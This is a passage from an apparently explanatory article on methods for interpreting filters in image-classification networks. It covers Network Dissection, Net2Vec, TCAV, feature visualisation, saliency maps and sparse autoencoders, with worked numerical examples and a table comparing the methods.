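One would train a forest on the means and another on both the means and the entropies, then compare their losses on new images. If the losses were equal, a plain average would serve as well as CENT. In Alain and Bengio's untrained network, random layers alone cut the error on digits by three-quarters, which strengthens the case for testing CENT with random filters.

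### Matching filters to labelled concepts

A probe can show that a layer distinguishes cats from cars, but not whether it relies on fur, wheels or background. Several methods therefore compare filters with concepts that people have labelled.

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have labelled the pixels showing many objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each filter, it sets a threshold that only the strongest 0.5% of responses exceed, then enlarges the feature map to the size of the image. The filter's score for a concept is the number of pixels that are both above the threshold and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are either. If a filter is above its threshold on 200 pixels, wheels cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a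 detector of its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

The overlap score and mutual information can give opposite results. A filter that fires everywhere except on wheels has zero overlap with them, but its response shows exactly where they are. A filter may also match a concept well but carry little information about the class, if the concept occurs in every class.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters are special by mixing the filters of a layer with a random rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The mixed layer was just as useful for classification, but far fewer of its units matched a concept. A rotation leaves the layer's joint information about the class unchanged but changes the information in each unit, so findings about single filters depend on the particular axes that training produced.

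Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues obtained more modest results with their detectors for 105 object parts. Only 34 of the parts emerged, even after they trained a correction to move and resize each detection to fit the part. These were mostly large or distinctive parts such as torsos, heads and wheels. Human judges matched 7% of filters to parts and found that about 10% responded consistently to something else, such as a colour. They could not name a consistent meaning for most filters.

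Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that filters seemed more like part detectors to earlier researchers because those researchers may have noticed mainly the most discriminative filters, which match parts more often than the rest.

Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, lets a concept be represented by several filters instead of one. It learns a weight for every filter in a layer so that the weighted sum of their maps shows where the concept appears in an image. This makes it a linear probe that predicts a label for each position. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several filters, and that a single filter often helped to represent several concepts. Low scores for all the individual filters in a layer are therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks a concept.

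None of these scores shows whether the network uses the concept. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes a step further:

1. Collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate them by a layer's responses. Its weights form a vector v that points towards the concept.
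3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class score would change if the layer's responses moved slightly in the direction v.
4. Report the share of images for which the score would rise.

Step 3 multiplies v by the gradient, which lists how fast the class score changes with each response. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness would raise the zebra score for that image. If the result is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. Step 4 uses only the sign, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Random pictures can also produce high scores, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and test whether the concept's scores differ from those of random pictures.

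"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) on networks trained on pictures with captions printed on them, some of which named the wrong class. Removing the captions then showed how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores for captions and for image content agreed with this independent measure.

### Pictures of what excites a filter

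Feature visualisation needs no labels. A researcher either collects the real images that activate a filter most, or starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise the filter's response. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that such pictures encourage the assumptions that the picture is typical of what the filter responds to, that the filter has a clearly defined function, and that the filter is typical of the network.

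In an example from Ferenc Huszár, the image that maximises a filter's response looks like none of the images the filter normally responds to. The filter responds to random noise, which looks like static on a screen, but the image that maximises its response may be a plain grey square. Noise with 10,000 independent pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly always lies at a distance of about 100 from uniform grey. If the filter responds more strongly the closer an image is to grey, the grey square gets the highest response.

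Real images avoid this problem but can also mislead. For example, one AlexNet unit looked like a butterfly detector in the images that activated it most strongly, but it detected butterflies poorly. Visualisation can suggest what a filter detects, and a measure that counts hits and misses can then test the suggestion.

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that seem to have mattered for one decision. Leavitt and Morcos review evidence against many of them. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights were replaced with random ones or the network was trained on shuffled labels. Random weights and shuffling also serve as controls for mutual information and probes. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. In another study, showing people saliency maps did not help them predict a network's answers.

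### Learned directions in place of filters

The rotation experiment and Net2Vec both raise the question of whether single filters are the right units to measure. To reduce computation while preserving accuracy, Nasiri used principal component analysis to replace the filters in each layer with a smaller set of orthogonal ones. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to find more directions than there are filters.

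Let y be the list of a layer's responses. The autoencoder computes a longer list of features z and tries to reconstruct y from them:

z = max(0, Wy + b)

ŷ = Dz + d

Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on feature size that keeps most features at zero for any one image. For a filter like the earlier one that responded to wheels, legs and paws, this might lead an autoencoder that also reads the other filters to assign the three to separate features.

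Together, the features can't contain more class information than the layer, but they may make that information easier for people to interpret.

Mutual information is low for features that are rarely active, even for a perfect Monarch detector. This may be why *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses label entropy instead.

That paper examined how CLIP, a model that links images with text, changes when researchers adapt it to a new classification task. Features that existed before the adaptation could explain most of the improvement. This fits the evidence from convolutional networks, which also contained much of the information needed for new classes before fine-tuning.

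Much of the recent work studies models like CLIP, whose image encoders often aren't convolutional. An exception is Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to early layers of a convolutional network. It found detectors for curve orientations that had seemed missing when researchers examined filters one at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues scored features by the similarity of the images that activate them, and found the autoencoders' features more consistent than the model's own units. They also altered features in CLIP's image encoder, which changed what a connected language model wrote about the picture. Such an intervention gives evidence that later processing uses a feature, which the feature's score alone can't provide.

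Information-based scores for single units are also still developing. The 2026 profiles and concept scores described earlier were designed for spiking networks and networks that process tabular data, but the same calculations would work for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in the labels they require and in whether they say anything about what the network uses.

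| Method | Labels needed | What it examines | Evidence that the network uses it | Use on classes absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information from a histogram | Classes | One filter | None | Yes, with labelled images of the new classes |
| CENT features with a random forest | Classes, for the forest | The entropy of a map or layer | None | Yes, with labelled images of the new classes |
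| Probe on the responses | Whatever the probe predicts | Usually a whole layer | None | Yes, with labelled images of the new classes |
| Network Dissection | Concepts, marked in each image | One filter | None | Yes, for concepts that people have marked |
| Net2Vec | Concepts, marked in each image | A weighted sum of filters | None | Yes, for concepts that people have marked |
| TCAV | Example pictures of a concept | A direction in a layer | The effect of a small change on a class score | New concepts, but only for classes that the network can output |
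| Feature visualisation | None | Usually one filter | None | Yes, but it gives no measure of class information |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but labels help to interpret the features | Learned directions | Only if researchers alter the features | Yes, if the features cover what distinguishes the new classes |

A negative result also means something different for each method. A histogram estimate near zero, with suitable bins and enough images, is good evidence that a filter's pooled response carries little information about the class, but it doesn't test the rest of the feature map or the filter's combinations with other filters. A probe may fail because it is too weak or had too few training examples. Network Dissection can miss a filter's meaning because its dataset has no labels for the relevant concept, and a sparse autoencoder can miss a direction because it has too few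 features or the pattern was rare in its training images.
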